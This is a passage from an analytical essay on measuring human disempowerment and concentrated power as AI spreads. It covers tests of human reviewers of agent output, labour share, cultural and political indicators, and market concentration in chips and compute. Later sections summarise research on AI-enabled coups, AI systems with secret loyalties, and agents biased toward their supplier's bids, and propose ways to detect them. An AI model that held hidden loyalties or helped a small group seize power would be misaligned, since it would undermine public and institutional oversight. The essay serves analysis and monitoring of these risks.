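*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgment in science, recommends starting from a case with an independently verified answer and changing one thing. It also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to look for errors. The same comparison would help a city decide what to fix. If officials catch 30% of planted errors in normal work and 80% when told to look for them, they have the skill but lack the time or attention. If they catch 30% both times, they may need training or better information.

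*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this kind. In the study, 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of checks in two others, and contained a defect that the checks didn't detect in the remaining two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

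Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Asking reviewers how confident they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. Advanced programmers found and fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

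Measures of effort gave mixed results. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code. They spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. An employer who judged reviewers by how much they typed could therefore reward people who catch fewer defects.

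The study also shows that catch rates depend heavily on the design of the test. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so a city's choice of which errors to plant could largely determine its result. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between. These groups were small, but the difference suggests that an obvious planted error could make reviewers more alert for the next case without changing how they usually work. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Practice may explain some of this increase, but feedback might be an easy way to improve review.

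A test with too many errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that planted defects can overstate detection, and cites research on how rarity affects human search. If 2% of real recommendations are wrong, a test with 50 planted errors at the same rate needs 2,500 cases. A small city might need a year to collect that many, so it may have to accept a less realistic test.

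*Counting the Bandages* also offers a rule for deciding when review is unnecessary. An institution can be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below q after about 3/q independently checked cases with no errors. The paper's own AI system drafted 140 briefs without a natural error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1% with the same confidence. A city that could tolerate errors in one of every 200 awards would need about 600 error-free cases.

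That rule can justify skipping review on grounds of accuracy, but the city may still be unable to refuse or replace the agent later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. Giving a city's officials a test of similar difficulty every year would show whether this is happening to them.

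### Seeing an error and acting on it

A reply to the forum post objects that oversight can fail even when people see the error. Staff may keep quiet because they fear liability, or the institution may respond too slowly. An official may also have to explain to a manager why they overrode an agent, but not why they agreed with it.

Planted errors can help to find out how often this happens, if the city follows them beyond the moment of review. Suppose comparable officials, working through the same 50 cases in a confidential exercise, spot 30 of the errors. In normal work, officials reject only 15, and the department corrects nine of those before the contract is due. The catch rate is 30%, but people could have caught 60% and the institution acted on 18%. Better training would do little about the gap between 60% and 18%. (The city would of course have to withdraw any planted errors that got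 through before they cost a real bidder a contract.)

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring reviewers to give a written reason for agreeing with an AI system as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. It also suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation. These records would be useful data because they would show how often reviewers change their minds to match the system, though someone would still have to check whether they were right to do so.

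People can become less deferential to a tool over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Measuring their decisions only in the first months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

### Agency audits

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop agency evaluations to test whether AI systems are pushing people out of decisive coalitions, swaying results or affecting which options people see. They also propose minimum levels of human participation and checks on whether institutions could restore human decision-making. In June 2026, Boudreaux said that RAND was still developing what it calls agency audits for governments, companies and researchers to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions.

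Auditing a model alone would miss most of what matters, because one city might use the model to draft memos while another might let it choose who receives awards. Auditors would have to specify the decision, the people involved and what the agent may do. To count the humans in a decisive coalition, they would also need to know the institution's rules, including informal ones such as a mayor's habit of blocking awards.

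Agenda control is easier to test in advance. Auditors could give an agent many sets of twenty bids, with one bid in each set from the company that supplies the agent, and then repeat the test with that company's name changed. If the company's bids are shortlisted more often under its real name, the city would have a reason not to let the agent draw up shortlists, even if the city's committee were all human.

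## Measuring human influence over the economy, culture and government

Nobody can audit every committee in a country, so measuring human influence over a whole society requires statistics that cover millions of decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and government. Governments already publish data for some of them. For others, researchers would first have to decide what to count. Many indicators measure how much AI does, but AI can do more without people losing influence.

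### Workers' share of income

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It matters for disempowerment because people whose work is needed can strike or quit, and because wages let them influence what the economy produces. If AI replaced most human work, the labour share should fall.

The share of output paid to workers as compensation, called the labor share, is already at a record low in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, in a series that began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

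Most of the fall in the US labor share came before AI agents. Barr, of the US Federal Reserve, dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the share had averaged 55.6% so far this decade. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of manufacturing jobs overseas, and more recently to automation and perhaps AI. In the latest year the share fell by 1.6%, or about 0.9 percentage points, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). That is roughly twice the average pace since 2000. AI may have contributed, but an ordinary swing in profits may have too.

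Workers' measured share of income depends on the definition. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses the share of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy. The Bureau's figure leaves out farms, government, non-profit organisations and households. Kulveit and colleagues, using a third source, describe a share of about 60% that has been stable for over a century. Comparing that 60% with the 49.6% would show a large fall, but part of it would come from the change of definition.

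A change of a few tenths of a point in one quarter also means little, because the Bureau revises its figures. It had earlier put the second quarter at 52.8%, but in November it called 53.0% the lowest on record, so the revisions it published at the same time must have raised the second-quarter figure.

A falling share does not have to make workers poorer. Suppose an economy's output doubles while total wages rise by 10%, with prices and the number of workers unchanged:

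| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 66 |
| Profits, rent and other capital income | 40 | 134 |
| Labour share | 60% | 33% |

Workers can buy 10% more than before, but their share of income has almost halved. This is relative disempowerment. A much milder version has occurred in the US, where real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 while the labour share fell.

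The example doesn't specify who gets the 134 units. If pension funds spread them across the population, people may still direct most of the economy as owners. If five families get them, power has become more concentrated, but humans still hold it. Humans as a whole have lost influence only if AI systems decide how to use the money and nobody can overrule them. The labour share is therefore better evidence about workers' leverage than about human influence in general. It can also miss shifts in income between workers, because a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's both count as labour income.

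### Counting AI's own share

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to count AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. Highfill and Samuels point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no line item for AI. An agent that does an accountant's job falls under headings such as software and computing equipment.

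The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) could measure AI's contribution to the economy in a "satellite account", as it has done for tourism and the marine economy. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that BEA would choose the relevant product categories, isolate the AI part of each, and then calculate its contribution to output, employment and pay. Isolating the AI part is difficult because the accounts have no category that contains only AI products. Changing the government's data collection would take many years, so BEA would probably need company reports or private data.

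In June 2026, BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. They are meant to cover the production of AI, including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. This differs from the quantity Kulveit and colleagues want, because AI production includes human work, such as that of an electrician who wires a data centre. Data centres are also built before they are used, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) forecasts that revenue from finished data centres will add to GDP on a scale comparable to the investment needed to expand them. Measured AI production could therefore rise sharply before the agents in those data centres had done any work.

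*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating how much income goes to AI as a form of capital, made up of software, data and computing power. It shows that cloud services hide much of this income. Suppose a law firm earns 100, pays 60 in wages, rents AI services for 20 and keeps 20 as profit. The accounts treat the rented AI as a purchase, like stationery, so the firm adds only 80 of value and its labour share is 60/80, or 75%. If it owned the same AI system, it would add 100 and its labour share would be 60%. The other 20 is counted as the AI company's income, so the total for the economy may be right, but the figures for law firms understate how much they rely on AI.

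Their US data, which run to 2024, show this pattern, with the share of income going to digital capital rising mainly in the industries that produce software. Adding cloud payments back noticeably raised the share for other industries, but the data could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing.

Falling prices could make AI's share of income misleading, even with perfect accounts. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of frontier AI, adjusted for capability, fell by about 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, though this trend is rough because it rests on 19 price observations. At that rate, the amount of AI work bought must grow by about 63% a year to keep spending level. AI's share of income could therefore stay flat while AI took over a growing share of tasks, so a measure of the work AI does should be reported alongside its share of income.

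### Decisions and spending without a human

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without human supervision. Both measure control more directly than income does. Official statistics do not yet seem to cover either.

Measuring human influence over the economy requires a way to count decisions, but a simple count can mislead. If an agent orders fuel every day and a manager used to sign one annual contract, 365 AI decisions replace one human decision, even though the firm buys the same fuel. Researchers could instead examine the twenty largest financial commitments at each firm in a sample and find out who proposed them, who compared the alternatives and who could have refused. Board minutes would probably list every commitment as the board's decision, so researchers would need the drafts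 and messages behind the minutes, which companies have good reasons to keep private.

Unsupervised spending could mean money that an agent commits without a person approving each payment. A simple total would exaggerate the influence of trading systems, because an agent that buys and sells the same $100 bond a thousand times makes $100,000 of purchases but doesn't own the bond at the end. The total would also miss payments that a person approved without reading. It would help to record the net amount committed, each agent's spending limit and how much of the money people could still get back.

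Kulveit and colleagues also cite consumer spending, which makes up around 70% of US GDP, as evidence that human wants drive the economy. But this figure would be slow to reflect a loss of human influence. If every household let an AI agent choose its food, clothes and insurance, statisticians would still count the purchases as consumer spending.

### Who makes culture, and who keeps people company

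The main proposal for culture is to measure how much widely consumed content comes primarily from humans and how much from AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas have so far needed people to spread them, which limited how harmful the ideas could become. They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and larger audiences for their art but remain marginal within modern states. Human music and film could similarly thrive while shaping less of what most people see and hear.

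*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring human influence over culture by weighting works by the attention they receive. The number of works alone is a poor guide. If 900 AI-made videos get 100 views each and 100 human-made videos get 10,000 each, AI has made 90% of the videos but received only 8% of the views.

Researchers also have to find out who made each work, and AI-made advertising in the US elections of November 2026 shows how hard that is. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that month that more than 70% of them did not disclose it. A count based on disclosure would therefore have included fewer than 66 of the videos. If half of the undisclosed videos had carried a label, that count would have more than doubled, even if campaigns had used AI no differently. The 220 also include only the videos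 that researchers recognised as AI-made, and the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing.

Spending figures have a different weakness, which is that they combine very different uses of AI. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The ads ranged from stand-ins for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The total is also weak evidence of whether AI gained influence at people's expense, since human campaigners presumably chose most of the messages.

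Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, argue that synthetic content had so far been more or less irrelevant to the decline of democracies. They also expect that when a tool helps one side in an election, the other side will copy it in the next. In 2026 about 90% of the AI-generated ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, so the other side had not yet done much copying.

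Human-AI relationships are the other main cultural indicator. Researchers can use surveys and company records to roughly estimate how many people have them, but that number doesn't show whether the relationships replace human contact. Suppose two people each spend 20 hours a week with friends and family. If one adds 5 hours with an AI companion and the other replaces 4 of the 20 hours with it, both spend 80% of their social time with humans, but only the second has lost human contact. Researchers should therefore report hours spent with people as well as the share of social time spent with them, and ask whom people turn to before an important decision.

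Sahoo combines such measures into a Cultural Human Influence Index:

Index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

A proposed index of human influence over culture combines four weighted measures, but has no data yet. Production is the human share of widely consumed works, and selection is the human share of decisions about what to distribute. Participation compares contact between humans with contact between humans and AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made and AI-selected culture with that of human culture. The weights add up to 1, and citizens' assemblies would help to set them.

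With equal weights, a fall in selection from 0.5 to 0.2 and a rise in diversity from 0.6 to 0.9 would leave the index unchanged. More varied AI output would hide the fact that humans had lost much of their say over what people see. Sahoo's rule would still trigger a review, because a large fall in any one component is enough. But diversity arguably doesn't belong in the index at all, since AI systems could produce a highly varied culture in which humans had no part.

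Sahoo also argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to detect because culture shapes what people want, and therefore whether they mind losing influence. This is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys. It also makes the claim hard to test, since one could treat both complaints and contentment as signs of a loss. Asking people now what they would regard as a loss, and revisiting their answers in ten years, would at least make the claim falsifiable.

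### Laws, enforcement and taxes

Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough indicator of whether humans can understand the law. Laws are mostly public, so software could count their words, exceptions and cross-references over many decades. But a two-line law that let a ministry's AI agents write all the rules would score as simple, and a law could score as complex because it sets out a right of appeal. Human lawyers also wrote a lot of unreadable tax law without AI, so complexity alone doesn't show that AI has made the law harder to understand.

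A more direct test would give legislators and citizens a short case and ask what the law requires, once with an AI assistant and once without. If they answer 80% of questions correctly with the assistant and 30% without, they can still use the law, but their understanding depends heavily on whoever supplies the assistant.

To measure AI's role in drafting laws, a parliament could record which bills began as AI drafts and how much of the text people changed. These records wouldn't show who decided the content, because a minister may have dictated every provision to the AI system, or a person may have typed a bill based entirely on an AI system's list of options.

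One useful measure of human influence over law enforcement is the number of people a government needs to carry out an order, since each of them could refuse. If clearing a protest once took 500 officers and now takes 20 people supervising drones, far fewer people can refuse, although the law on protests may be the same. However, governments keep much of this information secret, and staff numbers can fall for harmless reasons such as lower crime.

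Tax data are much easier to get. Governments that depend on taxes from human work have a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably cooperative. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

Maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is the labour share, and ε is an elasticity that determines how much labour income remains to be taxed. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, and 25% when it is 33%. In the economy whose output doubled, the maximum rises from 37.5 to 50 units, so the government could collect more from workers than before while depending on them less.

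Like Kulveit and colleagues, Irwin and colleagues draw a comparison with oil states. They claim that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia. Norway also has large oil revenues and is a democracy. The source of a government's money is therefore evidence about its incentives, but a weak guide to how it treats people. Measured revenue from labour also falls if a country replaces part of its income tax with a sales tax, even though the same workers may be paying from the same wages.

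### Following a vote to its effect

The most direct measure of human political influence is whether votes still change what happens. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, Political Wire reported that month. According to Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

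These results show that voters could defeat an industry with a great deal of money. To find out whether they got what they voted for, researchers would have to follow each measure through several stages:

1. What did the measure require, and was it binding?
2. Did it survive lawsuits and any state law that overrides local ones?
3. Did officials refuse a permit that they would otherwise have granted?
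4. Did the developer build somewhere nearby instead?
5. Did electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which opponents had cited, turn out differently than they would have without the vote?

Suppose voters pass 40 measures to block data centres, and 30 survive in court. Officials then stop projects in 20 places, but 12 of the developers build in neighbouring towns on the same electricity grid. Half of the measures stopped a local project, which would satisfy a voter who cared about noise. Only 8 of the 40 kept a data centre off the grid, which is the result that matters to a voter who cared about electricity bills.

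Researchers often study the effects of votes by comparing places where a measure narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed. The industry won only one vote in this election, so almost no such comparison is possible. Researchers could use towns that held no vote instead, but opposition there was probably weaker to begin with. They would also need to know how often local votes on other kinds of construction took effect before AI, because courts and state governments have always overruled some of them, sometimes to protect people's rights.

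### What democracy indices capture

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) rates countries largely by asking experts about matters such as elections, courts and civil liberties. Lazar and Cuéllar use its data to report that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 more democratic. About 2.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in democracies that year, down from 3.9 billion of 7.5 billion in 2016.

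Indices like this are good at detecting open attacks on democracy, such as a rigged election or a government that ignores its courts. They also provide a baseline from before AI agents were common. Democracy was already in decline then, so a further fall in 2028 would not necessarily be due to agents. The share of people living in democracies can also jump when a large country crosses the threshold for being counted as one. If a country of a billion people fell just below it, the share would drop by 12 percentage points.

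Expert ratings of political institutions might miss a less visible loss of human influence. A council could win a fair election, debate in public and obey every court, yet vote only on options that an AI agent had selected. Experts would have little reason to lower its score. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that AI agents can damage democratic values without turning any democracy into an autocracy. They also consider election results a poor measure of AI's effect, because many other things influence how people vote.

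One way to measure human influence over government is to look at how citizens relate to public decisions and what freedoms they have. Since democracy involves delegation as well as participation, a fall in participation is not necessarily a loss. An index could include questions about whether a legislature's staff could prepare a budget without AI, or whether a citizen can get an official to reconsider an automated decision. Experts might not know the answers, so the index would also need some tests inside the institutions.

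### Adoption is not disempowerment

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard of indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society. Its stated concern is gradual disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many of the proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering from disempowering uses of AI. For example, if everyone uses AI to write code, the adoption figure is the same whether people are losing control of their software or getting far more of the software they want.

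The post suggests gathering other evidence, including interviews with people who use AI in a particular job or sector. An interviewer could ask a newspaper editor which choices the staff no longer make and whether they could start making them again. The post also proposes checking whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. It gives the example of an artist, who is empowered if they can realise a particular vision, and argues that making pictures by prompting an AI system is closer to curation.

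Users' ability to predict an AI system and their ability to steer it need separate tests, because a user can have one without the other. An applicant may know that a benefits agent rejects every late application, but be unable to make it accept a good excuse. An illustrator who generates fifty pictures until one fits can steer the result without being able to predict any single picture. Researchers could show users twenty new cases and ask what the system will do, then give them twenty results to aim for and count how many they achieve.

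The steering test should have a realistic time limit. A commenter on the post points out that programming sound waves directly can in principle produce any sound, but a piano empowers a composer much more. The test should also include people the system affects, such as the applicant, because a system that its operator controls perfectly may leave everyone else with no say.

Combining such tests with adoption figures could reverse the conclusion drawn from adoption alone. Suppose 60% of newsrooms use AI, and in a quarter of those, or 15% of all newsrooms, journalists can't get the system to produce the coverage they intend. A year later, 80% use AI, but only a tenth of those have the problem, or 8% of all newsrooms. Adoption has risen by a third, while the share of newsrooms with the problem has nearly halved. These tests cost far more than a survey question, so a country would have to run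 them on samples.

### When one loss leads to another

The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as an example of how power in one area can do harm in others. They recommend studying AI's part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying. Researchers could check, for example, whether companies that save money with agents then spend more on lobbying, whether the rules change in their favour, and whether they use more agents as a result.

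Evidence for a loop of this kind would have to show that a change in one area came first and altered what happened in the next. Three indicators worsening together would not be enough, because better AI models could raise AI's share of income, videos and legal drafting in the same year without any of these affecting the others. The evidence should also allow for effects in the opposite direction. In the data centre votes, for example, worries about electricity bills led people to use political power against an economic trend.

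Some indicators move together by definition. When the labour share falls, the maximum revenue from labour taxes falls with it. A composite index that included both would partly count the same loss twice. A reader might also take the fall in maximum tax revenue as proof that economic disempowerment had spread to the state.

Attempts to restore people's influence in one area can reduce it in another. Suppose a household earns 60 and pays 15 in tax, which leaves it with 45. Agents then take over much of its work. It now earns 20, pays 5 in tax and receives 40 in benefits, which leaves it with 55. Its income after tax and benefits has risen by 10, but it has gone from paying the state 15 to receiving a net 35 from it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution gives the state economic leverage over its citizens. Income and tax figures can't show whether the household has lost influence,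 because that depends largely on whether it can stop the government from cutting the payments.

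## Measuring how concentrated power is

A falling labour share can show that workers are losing influence, but not who is gaining it. To measure concentration, researchers have to compare how much power particular companies, governments and people hold. Market power is the easiest to measure, because firms publish sales figures and economists have a standard way to summarise them. But much of the power that AI could concentrate isn't bought and sold in markets, and most measures of it are still proposals.

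### Adding up squared market shares

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares of a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 100² = 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and 5 × 20² = 2,000 when five equal firms share it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

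Large firms account for most of the index because it squares each firm's share. Nvidia's 83% of AI chip sales by value contributes 6,889. The total would be 7,178 if one rival had the remaining 17%, and barely above 6,889 if hundreds of tiny firms shared it.

Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if its index exceeds 1,800. A merger between firms with market shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab. The antitrust agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. A firm with 83% would trigger this presumption by buying a rival with 1%, since 2 × 83 × 1 = 166. The merging firms can try to rebut the presumption. It applies only to mergers, so it does not cover a firm that reached 83% by selling better chips.

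The 1,800 threshold is partly a convention. The agencies adopted it in 1982, and their 2010 guidelines replaced it with 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They returned to 1,800 in 2023, and their new heads kept it in February 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A market that stayed at 2,000 throughout would have left the top category in 2010 and returned to it in 2023, even though its concentration never changed. Anyone tracking concentration over decades should therefore report the index itself.

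### Chips, computing power, models and applications

Companies design AI chips, other companies install them in data centres, developers use that computing power to build models, and vendors build applications on the models. Concentration differs between these layers, and the figure for each layer depends on the measure used.

The AI chip market looks less concentrated by computing power than by sales value. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia about 65.5% of the computing power that five leading makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and its figures give Google about 22%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share at about three-fifths in November 2026. Pricing probably explains part of the gap between these figures and Nvidia's 83% share by sales value. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google was the only direct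 customer for its chips until 2026 and paid suppliers such as Broadcom for them. Nvidia's customers, by contrast, also pay for Nvidia's profit.

Market shares also vary by region. In China, Nvidia had 34% of the market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

Ownership of the chips is more spread out than their manufacture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned roughly 25% of the world's AI computing power, Microsoft about 17%, Amazon 12%, Meta 11% and Oracle 5%, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. By Epoch AI's estimates, the combined share of the five US companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Stead and Hobbs claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google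 alone control over two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which total about 55% for those three.

Many developers use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their computing power.

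The table gives the index that follows from these figures. For ownership, it assumes that no other company owns more than Oracle does.

| What is measured | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by sales value, early 2026 | Nvidia, 83% | 6,889 to 7,178 | 1.4 |
| Chips by computing power, late 2025 | Nvidia, 66% | 4,800 | 2 |
| AI chips in China, early 2026 | Nvidia, 34% | At least 1,940 | At most 5 |
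| Ownership of computing power, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 1,200 to 1,400 | 7 to 8 |
| Use of computing power by five leading developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | 2,200 | 4.5 |

Chip-making is far above the antitrust threshold, while ownership of computing power is below it. Errors in the estimates are unlikely to change the chip-making result. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but if Google had shipped 1.5 times as much computing power as Voronoi reports, the index for chips would still be about 4,400.

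The choice of whom to include can matter much more. The last row of the table compares the five developers only with one another, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Its reference scenario has about 16 million units in operation, and measured against that total, the five developers contribute only 325 points to the index. The narrower comparison is better for studying who can build the most advanced models, and the wider one for studying who runs AI in general, including the systems that choose what people see on social media.

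One could measure concentration among models and applications by their shares of revenue, users or tasks completed. Applications are especially likely to look more competitive than they are, because many can be built on the same model. Suppose ten vendors each sell purchasing agents to a tenth of a country's cities, which gives an index of 1,000. If eight of them build on one developer's model and two on another's, the index for the underlying models is 80² + 20² = 6,800. A city that switched vendors to escape a biased agent might well get another agent built on the same model.

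Past shares can also be a poor guide to future ones. The Chinese finance site Eastmoney (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan strategist's report that Nvidia chips make up only 39% of the computing capacity that leading labs have contracted to buy. Concentration among users of computing power could rise instead. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Comparing growth rates would reveal such a change well before the index did.

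### How long an advantage lasts

Two developers can have equal market shares even if one has a much better model. A second measure of concentration is therefore how long others take to catch up with the leader. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful comparison because their makers can't easily take them back once people have copies.

By this measure, the leaders are only months ahead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap in a dangerous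 skill is more relevant than the average gap to the risk of a small group seizing power.

A lead of a few months could still be a large advantage. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for its mostly software tasks, then a leader three months ahead has models that can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rivals' models can. If progress sped up, the same lead would be a larger advantage.

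Both estimates also leave out the time before release. If a developer used a model internally for four months before selling access to it, and an open-weight model lagged the public version by three months, the developer would be seven months ahead. At METR's rate, that lead would mean being able to complete tasks almost four times as long. A monitoring scheme should therefore record when a developer's staff first used each model, which outsiders rarely know.

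Downloading a model doesn't give anyone the chips to run it on a large scale. A volunteer group with an excellent open-weight model and twenty chips could run a few agents, while a company with a million chips could run an enormous number. Most of that difference could remain even if open-weight models caught up with the best closed models.

### Market share is not control

The US Commerce Department sells no AI models, so it would not appear in any market index, but it has kept models off the market. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

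Contracts can also separate control from ownership. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, and part of another site. The rented chips count as xAI's in ownership data but as Anthropic's in usage data. Either company might have power over the other, because Anthropic needs the chips and xAI gets the money. To find out which has more, researchers would need to know who can end the contract, how much notice they must give, and how long it would take Anthropic to replace the chips or xAI to find another tenant.

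For each important model or data centre, researchers could list everyone, including governments, who can stop it, how quickly they can do so, and who can reverse the decision. The list would include regulators even though they have no market share, and it might leave out a large shareholder who can't vote.

### Who can use AI to seize power

A market index also treats each company as a single actor, so five equally powerful labs would have an index of 2,000 whether thousands of people shared control of them or five chief executives did. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within them. They think that if AI surpassed top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, a small group or even one person could use it to stage a coup, including in an established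 democracy.

They name three factors that would raise the risk. A few people could have exclusive access to the relevant capabilities. AI systems doing the work of soldiers or officials could be loyal to one leader. AI systems could also have secret loyalties, serving someone's interests without others knowing.

One could measure exclusive access by counting the people who can use a lab's best unreleased model for any purpose, and recording how much computing power they can run it on and who else can see what they do with it. Suppose two labs have equally good models. In one, six executives can use the model without leaving a record. In the other, four hundred people have access, and a separate team reviews every large job. The labs have the same market share and the same lead over open-weight models, but the first poses a much greater risk from exclusive access.

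Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which suggests another indicator. A defence ministry could calculate what share of its AI systems would stop working if one supplier failed, or could turn against the ministry if that supplier did. Counting contracts would be misleading if several suppliers used the same model, as in the example of the purchasing agents. Counting suppliers also wouldn't reveal whether a system had a secret loyalty, so Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine the systems themselves.

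### How many people have to cooperate

Control of the security forces matters more for a coup than market share does. One indicator, for both coups and ordinary law enforcement, is how many people must cooperate to carry out an order. For example, a protest that once took 500 officers to clear might now take 20 people supervising drones. If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰) for the officers and 82% (0.99²⁰) for the supervisors.

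This comparison makes the change look worse than it may be, because one refusal rarely stops 500 officers. If it takes 50 refusals to stop them, the order is almost certain to succeed, since only about five would refuse. But if any one of the 20 supervisors can ground all the drones, there is an 18% chance that someone stops the order, which makes the smaller group the better safeguard.

Researchers should record how many people must help carry out an order and the smallest number who could block it. The smallest group that could block an order is the counterpart of a minimal coalition that can settle a vote. Researchers should also record how quickly a leader could replace anyone who refused. Replacing a police unit might take weeks, while giving a supervisor's login to someone else might take minutes.

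The assumption of independence is unrealistic too. Soldiers are more likely to refuse an order if they expect others to refuse, so either many tend to refuse or none do. The 1% figure is also invented, and a government is unlikely to let researchers test it. Researchers can at least learn from laws and procurement contracts how many people must authorise the use of force and whether one supplier can disable the equipment. Other relevant information is often secret, so this is one of the hardest indicators of concentrated power to measure, even though it is one of the most important.

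### An index of power between groups

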